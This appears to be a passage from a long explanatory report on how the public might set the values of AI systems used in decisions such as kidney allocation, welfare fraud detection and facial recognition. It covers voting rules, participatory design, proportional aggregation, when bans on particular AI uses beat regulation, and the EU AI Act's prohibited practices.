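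Noothigattu and colleagues point out a weakness in how the method uses the answers. If 90% of people prefer one type of patient to another, the first type gets nine times the weight, even though people may think a transplant for that type is worth only slightly more.

How much stronger one patient's claim is than another's matters when the software adds up weights. Suppose patient types X, Y and Z have weights of 9, 4 and 1. A plan that treats one X and one Z scores 10 and beats a plan that treats two Ys, which scores 8. If people thought X's claim was only a little stronger than Y's, the weights might be 5, 4 and 1, and the second plan would win by 8 to 6. Everyone could rank the three types in the same order in both cases, so a survey that asks only which patient people prefer can't distinguish between them.

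### Twenty-three people and a food charity

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) involved people who were connected with the decision, unlike most respondents to these surveys. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. On a busy day, one dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

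The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but its stakeholders had different interests. Sending food to the nearest organisation would shorten volunteers' drives, but many donors are in wealthy areas, so poorer areas would get less. Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 people from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations.

Participants first said which facts the algorithm should consider. Each then built two models of their own views. For one, they repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, and software inferred how much weight they gave each factor. For the other, they scored each factor themselves. They could switch between the two methods, look at the decisions each model would make, and keep the model that represented them better. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models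 predicted people's choices with about 90% accuracy.

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the recommended organisations, how each group of stakeholders ranked them on average, and what makes each one stand out, then makes the final decision. On past donations, the algorithm spread food more fairly than the dispatchers had, without making journeys longer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's own managers made decisions.

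The people who eat the food did not take part. The researchers had no contact details for these people and thought them too unfamiliar with how the service ran, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were White. A hospital that copied the method would also be tempted to consult doctors and patient groups instead of patients, because they are easier to reach.

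Later projects have rarely given participants more power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on "participatory AI" and found that most asked people about particular settings instead of letting them make the main design decisions. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that in AI systems that combine models from many contributors, those models could vote by the Borda rule, as in WeBuildAI. But the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they stress that they did not put collective governance into practice.

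### Public input to language models

A language model answers questions on every subject, so people cannot set its behaviour by choosing a single weight. One way to shape its behaviour is "constitutional AI", in which developers train the model to criticise and revise its answers to fit a list of principles. The developer normally writes the list, but in 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic's researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with the company's own. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's version, and was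 about equally capable.

This exercise, known as Collective Constitutional AI, was research, and the public's constitution did not replace the company's. Anthropic did add one principle from it, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has consulted the public but kept the final decision. It funded ten experiments in democratic input in 2023, and in 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge how its models should behave. It then changed some passages of its Model Spec, the document that describes the models' intended behaviour, and declined to change others.

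Bachmann and colleagues criticise Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees and making no use of established results on voting. They compare choosing a constitution to electing a parliament, because both involve choosing several winners. Suppose 60% of participants support one list of ten principles, 40% support a different list, and the constitution has room for ten. If the most popular principles win, the larger group gets all ten. A proportional rule would give the larger group six and the smaller group four, but someone would then have to check that the ten don't contradict one another.

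### Deciding whether before deciding how

A vote on value weights comes late in the design of a system. By then somebody has decided that there will be a system, what data it will learn from and what it will try to achieve. Bachmann and colleagues identify a series of points at which people could decide together. For a system that helps to allocate kidneys, the questions might look like this:

| Stage | What people could decide |
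|---|---|
| Authorisation | Should AI help to choose between patients at all, and what standard must it meet first? |
| Data | Which past transplants should it learn from? |
| Labels | What counts as a successful transplant? |
| Type of model | Would people accept a less accurate forecast in return for one they can understand? |
| Objective | How much should waiting count against years of life gained? |
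| Alignment | Which ethical principles should guide its answers? |
| Evaluation | Has the finished system met the standard? |
| Use | What further information may it look up? |

Authorisation can be a simple yes or no. Bachmann and colleagues are more interested in conditional approval, since nobody knows in advance how well a system will work. People would agree beforehand on what to measure and on binding thresholds that the system would have to meet before it could be used. For software that filters job applications, one condition might be a limit on bias. Each new use would need its own approval, because people may accept a model for one purpose but not for another.

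Bachmann and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds with procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or strategic answers. But the median may be too permissive. Suppose the highest error rates that five people would accept are 1%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 10%. The median is 5%, so a system with an error rate of 4% would pass even though two of the five would refuse it. If approval required four of the five, the limit would be 2%. This stricter rule resists exaggeration for the same reason the median does, and it seems better suited to high-stakes decisions.

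Bachmann and colleagues have not tested their proposed framework, and they know of no method for choosing the measures and thresholds at the same time. They also warn that developers can use technical requirements as an excuse to ignore the public. Restricting the vote to designs that can do the job would make that excuse harder to use, but someone would still have to judge which designs qualify.

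### Can a majority override everyone else?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what happens to minorities when software averages people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues do. They imagine a population of two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same values. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on about half of all cases.

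If the minority makes up a share *α* of the population and the angle between the groups is *φ*, the average arrow lies at an angle *θ* from the majority's, where

tan *θ* = *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*)

The minority gets its way in a fraction *θ*/*φ* of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that the minority wins |
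|---|---|
| 17% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 83% | 13% |
| 94% | 4% |

The minority has the least influence when it disagrees most with the majority, because arrows that point in nearly opposite directions largely cancel out, and what remains points in the majority's direction.

These results assume that everyone answers honestly. If the groups answer strategically, the majority can exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's answers completely. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups reach a point where neither wants to change its answers. They reach that point only if the majority is large enough and the two groups' values are fairly close. Otherwise, each group keeps wanting to change its answers in response to the other's, as the five committee members did under the mean.

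The model deliberately simplifies by treating groups as uniform, which real groups are not. Averaging also looks better when compared with voting on each case, which would let a united majority win every dispute even if everyone were honest. The median has the same drawback. In the committee of five, the median would be the same if the members who want 20% and 30% had both said 60%.

In a plain-language summary with the same title, Feffer (2023) discusses other rules. One is to pick a person at random and use that person's weights. Nobody then gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of prevailing, but people may dislike letting a stranger decide. The median is robust for one weight but harder to apply to several. Suppose three people each give 60% to a different consideration and 20% to each of the other two. The median for every consideration is 20%, so the three weights add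 up to only 60%, and someone has to decide how to scale them up. Taking the median of each weight separately can also let groups gain by coordinating their answers, although no individual can gain by lying alone.

Another approach is to share influence across many decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested proportional voting rules on the Moral Machine data. In a small experiment, a single model trained on everyone's answers behaved much like a rule that favours the majority, whereas proportional rules take account of each voter separately. Under a proportional rule, a group making up 30% of voters could expect to decide about 30 of every 100 disputed cases. This would be a fair way to allocate food deliveries. With kidneys, however, two pairs of patients with identical records could get opposite decisions because a different group decided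 each case. That would sacrifice equal treatment, which is the best argument for a fixed rule.

Voting rules also can't protect people from a prejudice that most voters share. A legislature can protect them by barring algorithms from using certain factors, as German law does for the age and sex of people in a self-driving car's path.

### Are survey answers considered judgements?

A visitor who spends a few seconds on a cartoon of a crash has not thought hard about ethics. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that many of their voters may have been poorly informed or hasty, but expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when software combines the answers. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but not for ones people share, such as overlooking that a patient on dialysis gets weaker while waiting.

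The questions people are asked also limit what they can say. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes this objection to algorithms that assign pupils to schools. It argues that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice, and calls for forms of participation that let people express more. A parent can rank five schools but can't use the ranking to say that all five need more money. Similarly, someone asked to choose between A and B can't answer that the hospital should try to find more donors.

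Even careful answers may not fit the software's model. Most of these projects assume that people add up weighted considerations. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which many people instead followed rules with cut-offs. Someone might ignore waiting time until it reaches five years and then treat it as decisive. Software would still find weights for this person. Those weights might predict most of the person's choices, but they would misrepresent the reasons and could fail on unusual cases.

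WeBuildAI deals with some of this by letting people state their rules, see the consequences and revise them. In *The compromise of the machines*, Farmer goes further and proposes giving the question to a citizens' assembly, whose members hear evidence and try to reach a shared conclusion. Farmer expects people to find more common ground once they notice how much of their disagreement comes from emotional reactions to particular examples, and expects the losing side to find the result less alien than one imposed by a ballot. Both hopes are plausible, but Farmer cites no experiment that confirms them, and an assembly of 100 people leaves out nearly everyone affected by its decision. The assembly could still draft a formula for a wider vote.

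Farmer also thinks machines create a special difficulty for liberal democracies. People with different moral views can often support the same policy for different reasons, so the state doesn't have to decide who is right. But Farmer argues that an AI system must be given the moral principles themselves. That may be true of a machine that has to handle any situation, but it isn't true of the kidney formula. Two people can agree that waiting should count for 65%, one because queues are fair and the other because long dialysis does harm.

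### Does a vote hide the moral choices?

In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to deal with people's conflicting feedback on AI systems. Baum and Slavkovik reply that combining people's opinions still requires moral judgement, but moves it to where fewer people notice it. Someone has to decide who may take part, how to measure their views and which rule to use to combine them.

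The committee of five is a simple example. A hospital could truthfully announce that "the members set the weight at 55%", but A got the kidney because of the decision to use the mean. The system built by Noothigattu and colleagues has a subtler version of the same problem. They prove that once software has averaged everyone's weights, all the common voting rules, including the Borda rule, produce the same winner. So the averaging, not the choice of voting rule, settles how much a minority counts, which people would otherwise have argued about.

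Baum and Slavkovik illustrate their point with a system that decides whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Public access and historical importance favour leaving it up, while the child's dignity counts against it. Removing it protects the child but suppresses history. If the system counts the considerations in favour, leaving the photograph up wins by two to one. If it compares only the most important consideration for each option, it may rate both options equally bad. The two methods can therefore give different results from the same facts and values.

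They also question whether everyone's view should always count equally, and whether some matters should go to a vote at all. The decision to refuse a kidney, for example, clearly belongs to the patient alone. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that individuals should have the final say on certain personal questions, and proved that no rule can always respect both this right and unanimous preferences.

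Even so, Baum and Slavkovik do not reject collective decisions. They want the assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge and revision. A hospital could do much of this by publishing the individual answers, without names, and showing who would get the kidney under the mean, the median and a proportional rule. It should also choose the rule before it sees the answers, so that no one can use the choice of rule to decide who gets the kidney.

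### Which systems do people say they want?

Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans which of three equally accurate kinds of AI system they would prefer for 16 purposes. The first can't explain how it reaches its decisions. The second explains its decisions accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign. The third also explains its decisions accurately, and its reasoning mirrors that of "a thoughtful, informed person".

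A clear majority chose the human-like system for five of the purposes, including medical allocation, bail, military targeting and advice on moral dilemmas. People were least likely to care whether the system was human-like for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. When asked about kidney allocation, most participants ranked a human-like system first if they could understand and modify it. The same system ranked second if they could not modify it, ahead of a modifiable system with unfamiliar reasoning. More than a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information.

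The descriptions probably influenced the answers, since few people would choose "foreign" reasoning over that of a thoughtful person. Participants also could not choose to have no AI, and it is unclear what equal accuracy means when there is no agreed right answer. Still, the results suggest that people would prefer a readable formula to an opaque model that made similar decisions.

They also reveal a difficulty for any system that people choose together. The survey asked each person what they would want from an AI that decides for them, but A and B need one decision between them. A formula can be easy for everyone to understand, and a group can keep the power to change it, but the formula can't reason as each member would. In the committee of five, a weight of 65% is exactly what one member wanted.

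## When is it better to abolish a use of AI altogether?

Voting on value weights makes sense only if people want an algorithm to help choose between patients A and B. They may not want one, and may prefer to ban the use. Supporters of a ban usually give at least one of four reasons:

- The use is wrong, however accurate the system is.
- AI can't do the task well enough.
- Mistakes do irreversible harm, and human control would exist only on paper.
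- Once the system exists, people will use it for purposes nobody approved.

### Wrong however accurate

Suppose a hospital used software to predict how much A and B would earn over the rest of their lives, and gave the kidney to the higher earner. Most people would object even if the predictions were always right. They should object equally to a committee that considered earnings without software, as Seattle's did when it weighed patients' income and wealth. The sensible rule would forbid anyone to choose between patients by their earnings, with or without AI.

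Banning AI specifically makes more sense when software does something people could never do by hand. No police force has enough officers to follow everybody who walks through a city, but cameras with facial recognition could come close. Selinger and Hartzog (2020), in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, warn that the technology gives American authorities an unprecedented way to monitor citizens. If the objection is to this surveillance, greater accuracy makes the problem worse.

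Critics also complain that facial recognition software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups and that officers trust it too much. The legal scholar Kugler raises both points in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Facial Recognition* (2023), but argues for regulation. Better software could fix the mistakes, so they are a weak reason for a permanent ban.

### Predicting what people will do

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues in detail that AI can't do "predictive optimization" well enough. It defines this as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend fits the definition. The definition excludes hand-written points formulas, which don't use machine learning, and software that only predicts which neighbourhoods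 will have more crime, which doesn't make predictions about individuals.

Wang and colleagues argue that the same seven flaws keep recurring.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail for defendants who seem likely to reoffend can make them more likely to do so |
| Developers predict what they can measure instead of what matters | ImpactPro, a health-care tool, uses patients' costs to estimate their medical needs, although people with poor access to care may cost less |
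| The training data don't match the people the system judges | In some places that use one American bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
| Lives are hard to predict | COMPAS can draw on 137 facts about a defendant, but predicts reoffending about as well as a formula that uses two |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups, and technical changes can't fully fix this | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after reports of racial bias in a similar one |
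| Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings | Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, and many had no way to correct false data |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed kidney score, Life Years from Transplant, would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, which gave them less reason to look after their kidneys |

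The kidney example is not very convincing, since few people would risk kidney failure to move up a queue, but Wang and colleagues report that it was one reason for rejecting the score.

To test their argument, they searched 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible cases of predictive optimization. They then chose eight that were important, still in use and well enough documented to study, including COMPAS, the Allegheny County child-abuse tool, and systems for hiring, lending and life insurance. They checked each system for seven flaws and found some evidence for all 56 combinations. The evidence was concrete in 22 and partial or circumstantial in the other 34, often because companies disclose so little.

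This is good evidence that the flaws are common, but it doesn't show how much harm each one does. The researchers also didn't measure the same flaws in the people who would otherwise decide. A judge can't foresee a defendant's future either, and may be harder to challenge than a score. AI has improved greatly since 2023, which may reduce some of the flaws, but even a better model can't learn about unreported crimes from arrest records. All four researchers contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), so they evidently think researchers can make progress on at least the first flaw.

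A developer's own tests may not reveal how badly a system will work. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an accuracy of between 0.76 and 0.83 on the scale used for the kidney survival score, where 0.5 means no predictive ability. An independent study in 2021 measured 0.63, and Wang and colleagues report that Epic later stopped selling the standard version. One of the tool's inputs during development was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

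Wang and colleagues want each such system presumed illegitimate until its developer answers their objections, but they don't call for a ban on all of them. They provide 27 questions about these objections. They would demand more of a system that decides whom to detain than of one that chooses who sees holiday adverts, and more when a person can't go elsewhere for a decision.

### Amsterdam's fraud model

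Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to avoid these flaws. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model that would replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of errors and save €2.4 million a year. It consulted experts, left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations.

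The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, got the city to drop some of the variables but still told it in March 2022 to stop the experiment. It wrote that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better safeguards might not have changed the council's mind. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition.

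The city went ahead. In its first test, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training, and most of the gap disappeared. They then used the model on all new applications for three months in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city carried out more investigations than before but found problems at about the same rate, and it shelved the model that November.

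Part of the difficulty was mathematical, because the first model's results suggest a bias against foreigners or against Dutch people, depending on what we count.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share who didn't need investigating among those it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

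These figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating, compared with 60% of the others. As long as those shares differ, an imperfect model can't make the two groups equal on every measure. Suppose it flagged 70% of the people who needed investigating and 30% of those who didn't, in both groups. Of 100 Dutch applicants, it would rightly flag 33 and wrongly flag 16, so about 33% of its flags would be wrong. Of 100 others, it would rightly flag 42 and wrongly flag 12, so only 22% would be wrong. The 47% and 60% may also be biased, because they depend on investigators' judgements.

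The city chose to equalise the measure in the first row of the table to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This is a reasonable choice between values, and better engineering can't remove the need to make it.

Amsterdam's experience supports both sides of the argument about bans. The city took care but still failed to build a fair and useful system, as the Participation Council had expected. But it found the problems in a limited pilot and stopped, which is what strict regulation is supposed to achieve. The old process was also unfair, since caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the algorithms researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to completely prevent discrimination by algorithms, but finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop using them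 to detect fraud.

### Sixty-one abandoned systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for other automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or decided not to use. They consulted experts and searched news reports and government documents in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61 cases, of which 32 were in policing and law and 12 in welfare and benefit fraud. A case could have several causes, and these were the most common:

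| What contributed to the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigations | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical reviews by official bodies | 12 |

Governments themselves more often doubted whether a system worked than whether it was fair. Public bodies acted late, stopping 31 of the systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and only 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that apparently came before any use.

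Nobody knows how many such systems governments run, so we can't tell whether 61 is a large share. The search was also more likely to find systems that journalists had written about, which probably exaggerates the influence of the media.

### Harm that nobody can stop or undo

Two of these systems did serious harm before anyone stopped them. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly claimed that thousands of people owed the government money, and ran for nearly four years despite official reviews and bad publicity. A Michigan system falsely accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center. In both places, people had to prove their innocence. Redden and colleagues link the two systems to bankruptcies, illness and family breakdown, harms that a refund can't undo.

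Irreversible harm and nominal human control are more dangerous together, because people can neither catch an error in time nor repair the damage. Neither is enough on its own to justify a ban, since surgeons risk irreversible harm every day and few people object that nobody checks a spam filter.

Even then, a ban may be a mistake. A self-driving car can kill someone before its passenger has time to react, yet banning Waymo's cars would probably lead to more injuries. Regulators can compare Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers, but outsiders are unlikely to get such a record for a weapon that chooses its own targets. The case for a ban is much stronger when nobody can test a system properly before relying on it.

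Both problems arise when a doctor has 30 seconds to approve the software's choice between patients A and B. But the hospital could give the doctor 20 minutes and both patients' files. Regulators should require that first, and consider a ban only if the hospital can't or won't do it.

### Systems that spread

Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even apparently harmless uses make people accept facial recognition, and that American law then makes mass surveillance almost inevitable. On this view, only a ban is enough. Uses could plausibly spread, because once a city has paid for cameras, software and a database of faces, each new kind of search costs very little. But similar reasoning could justify banning cameras or databases, so supporters who argue for a ban this way need evidence that legal limits on a system's purposes would fail.

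A Dutch case shows how weak such limits can be. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a system that linked government files to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law listed the kinds of data that officials could use, but the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that the list left out. Officials could keep a report on someone for two years without telling that person, and could tell the police and prosecutors about it on request. The law also left room for self-learning models, although the judges accepted that the government was not using them. Officials could therefore have greatly extended the system without asking parliament again.

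The court ruled that this law violated the right to private life, but it did not abolish the use of risk models to detect fraud. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology to do it. The main problem was secrecy. Nobody outside the government could check the risk model for bias, and people couldn't defend themselves against a report they didn't know about. Officials checked the results for errors, but the judges found this insufficient because the final selection was secret too. A new law with a public model, less data and independent review might well have satisfied them.

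When the plaintiffs complained that SyRI's projects had produced no results, the court replied that the government did not have to establish the system's effectiveness in advance. Wang and colleagues would have put the burden of proof on the government.

### What a ban can cost

Opponents of bans usually start with the lost benefits, which deserve weight when someone has measured them. In an opinion article reposted by Almendron, supporters of a ban on facial recognition acknowledge that police value it for catching criminals. In 2022, banning Smart Check would have appeared to cost Amsterdam €2.4 million a year, but that figure was a forecast, and the pilot did not support it.

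A ban can also leave people with a worse alternative. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing, and its caseworkers had biases of their own. Random checks would treat everyone equally, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 97 of every 100 checks would find no fraud. Wang and colleagues suggest simple published criteria, partial lotteries where a benefit is scarce, and reforms that make it less scarce. For welfare fraud, a clearer application form might prevent more mistakes than caseworkers or software could find.

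A ban can be defined too narrowly or too broadly. A ban on predictive optimization would probably have missed robodebt, which did harm by matching records and did not need machine learning. A ban on "AI in welfare" would cover robodebt if lawmakers defined AI broadly enough, but it could also forbid software that reads scanned forms. In R Street Institute's *Democrats Weigh Restricting Private-Sector Use of Facial Recognition*, the policy analyst Watney accuses campaigners of treating the worst uses of facial recognition as if they were the only ones, when it also protects privacy by unlocking people's own phones. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by naming the decision instead of the technology. For example, they could forbid officials to open a fraud investigation because of a score.

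People may also continue a banned use where it is harder to see. Redden and colleagues warn that police in some places with bans on facial recognition may already have tried this through outside companies such as Clearview AI. An opinion article in SC Media argues that some misuse is almost inevitable under any law, and that a ban gives up the chance to write rules and penalties for it. But a ban can also include penalties, and it can forbid officials to buy search results as well as to run the software. It may be easier to enforce than a complicated set of permissions, because an inspector who finds the system in use doesn't have to establish what it was used for.

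Finally, a ban can remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. Redden and colleagues count 13 American cities that banned facial recognition over concerns about bias and inaccuracy. If the software improved enough, those concerns would disappear, though objections to surveillance would remain. A ban based on poor performance should therefore have a review date, which is less necessary for a ban on a use considered wrong in itself.

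### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, later argued against many restrictions on AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can reliably estimate its risks in advance. They therefore favour resilience, preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, for example by reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

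Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it. They think such limits are hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could affect all their customers. These objections barely apply to a ban on a single use. If the law stopped hospitals from letting AI choose between A and B, anyone could still build a powerful model and use it for something else. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that "we can and must regulate" new high-consequence uses.

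Other parts of their argument do apply to single uses. They believe that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to hesitate before using moral objections to ban a private use of AI, such as a dating service that predicts which couples will last. It is a weaker reason not to ban the government from using AI to investigate citizens, because that ban limits officials' power rather than citizens' freedom.

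Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that regulation can set categories too early. They argue that calling all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" may be a mistake, because tasks within one field can differ from each other more than the fields do. This supports banning AI for particular tasks rather than across a whole field.

Resilience works best when people can recover from a mistake and learn from it. It does little for patient B, who can't get the kidney back even if the hospital later improves its procedures. Resilience also takes time to build, so there is less reason to rely on it if AI spreads faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

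### Measures short of a ban

Several weaker measures resemble a ban, and people sometimes confuse them with one.

| Measure | What it might mean for A and B |
|---|---|
| Ban | No hospital may use AI to choose between patients |
| Ban with exceptions | No hospital may do so unless a kidney would otherwise go to waste |
| Moratorium | No hospital may do so for three years, while researchers test the systems |
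| Burden of proof on the deployer | A hospital may do so once it has shown that its system meets a stated standard |
| Algorithmic resignation | A hospital may do so, but the system withdraws from some cases |

Exceptions can grow until they threaten the rule, as the one for organs that might go to waste did in American organ allocation.

A moratorium is useful if somebody uses the time to gather evidence. In VentureBeat's *Facial recognition policy makers debate temporary moratorium vs permanent ban* (2019), the policy analyst Mutale Nkonde preferred a moratorium for facial recognition because more testing and auditing could provide firmer legal grounds for a ban. But if the moratorium simply expires, the use becomes lawful even if nobody has tested the technology.

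When the deployer bears the burden of proof, the use stays forbidden until the deployer produces the evidence, and lawmakers don't need to act again to allow it. This works well for doubts about performance, as in Green's proposal for government algorithms. It doesn't help people who think the use is wrong however accurate the system is, since no evidence the deployer could produce would address their objection.

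Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, propose the mildest of these measures, algorithmic resignation, in which an organisation deliberately limits AI assistance in certain cases so that people decide without it. The reason might be the system's performance (such as low confidence in a prediction), the user's expertise (a junior doctor may benefit from advice that a senior one doesn't need), or the context (a law firm may allow AI for internal research but not for messages to clients). The system can hide its output completely or just display a warning.

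In the kidney formula, A and B have almost equal scores when waiting counts for 60%. The hospital could program the system to withhold its ranking whenever scores are less than one point apart and send those cases to a committee. Unlike an ordinary reviewer, the committee would decide without seeing the system's ranking.

This depends on the system recognising hard cases, and the language models that almost never chose to flip a coin between two patients would be poor at that. The organisation also decides when the system withdraws. Bhatt and Sargeant acknowledge that managers and employees may want different amounts of AI, and a manager who wants to save money can set the threshold so that the system hardly ever withdraws. Resignation is therefore a poor substitute for banning a use that people reject, though it is a good way to manage one they have accepted.

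### When a ban beats strict regulation

Strict regulation is usually better if it works, because it keeps the benefits. A ban is the better choice when these conditions hold:

1. No safeguard could answer the objection, or there is good evidence that the available safeguards fail.
2. People have a tolerable alternative, which may be a simpler algorithm.
3. Lawmakers can describe the forbidden decision precisely enough to leave harmless uses alone.
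4. Inspectors can find out when someone breaks the rule, including through a contractor.
5. A mistaken ban would do less harm, or be easier to reverse, than a mistaken permission.

SyRI did not clearly meet the first condition, because the court identified safeguards that the government had not tried. Smart Check came closer to meeting it by 2023, after several safeguards had failed, though a better model might still have worked. The evidence for ending Smart Check was clearer than the evidence for banning all future projects of its kind.

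For A and B, a ban on letting a model that nobody can interpret make the final choice could meet all five conditions. A regulator could not establish that the model chooses well, because there is no agreed right answer to test it against. The hospital could use a published formula or a committee instead. The law could name the decision precisely, and inspectors could check the records of how the hospital made it. Parliament could lift a mistaken ban, but it could not reverse the death of a patient who died waiting because of a mistaken permission. A ban on AI forecasts of survival would fail the second condition if the forecasts were better than doctors' own, because any method that counts years of life gained depends on such estimates.

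## What have bans on particular uses achieved?

American cities began banning police facial recognition in 2019. Since then the EU, several American states and at least one AI company have ruled out other uses. Researchers have hardly studied whether these bans left people better off, so most of the evidence is about what companies, police forces and governments did afterwards.

### Eight practices banned in Europe

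Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025, but each ban has limits.

| Banned practice | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Applies only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
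| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building facial recognition databases from scraped images | Applies only to untargeted scraping of the internet or security cameras |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain lawful |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling lawfully collected data remains lawful |
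| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Lawful for three purposes |

The word "solely" makes the ban on predicting crime fairly narrow. Police may still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime, so a tool that also uses someone's criminal record might be allowed. Nothing on the list would stop a hospital from letting AI choose between patients A and B. The Act also doesn't apply to military or national security uses.

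Live identification usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Police may use it only in countries that have passed a law allowing it, and only for these purposes:

- searching for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected of one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

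Police need permission from a judge or an independent authority before each use. In an emergency they can start without it but must apply within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete the data. They also have to assess the effect on people's rights beforehand.

If police search recorded footage instead, the Act treats the system as high-risk, so they can use it with safeguards. In March 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this violated Article 5. Whether it did depends partly on how soon after filming the police match the faces, because the Act counts matching after a short delay as live but doesn't say how short the delay must be.

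The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower.

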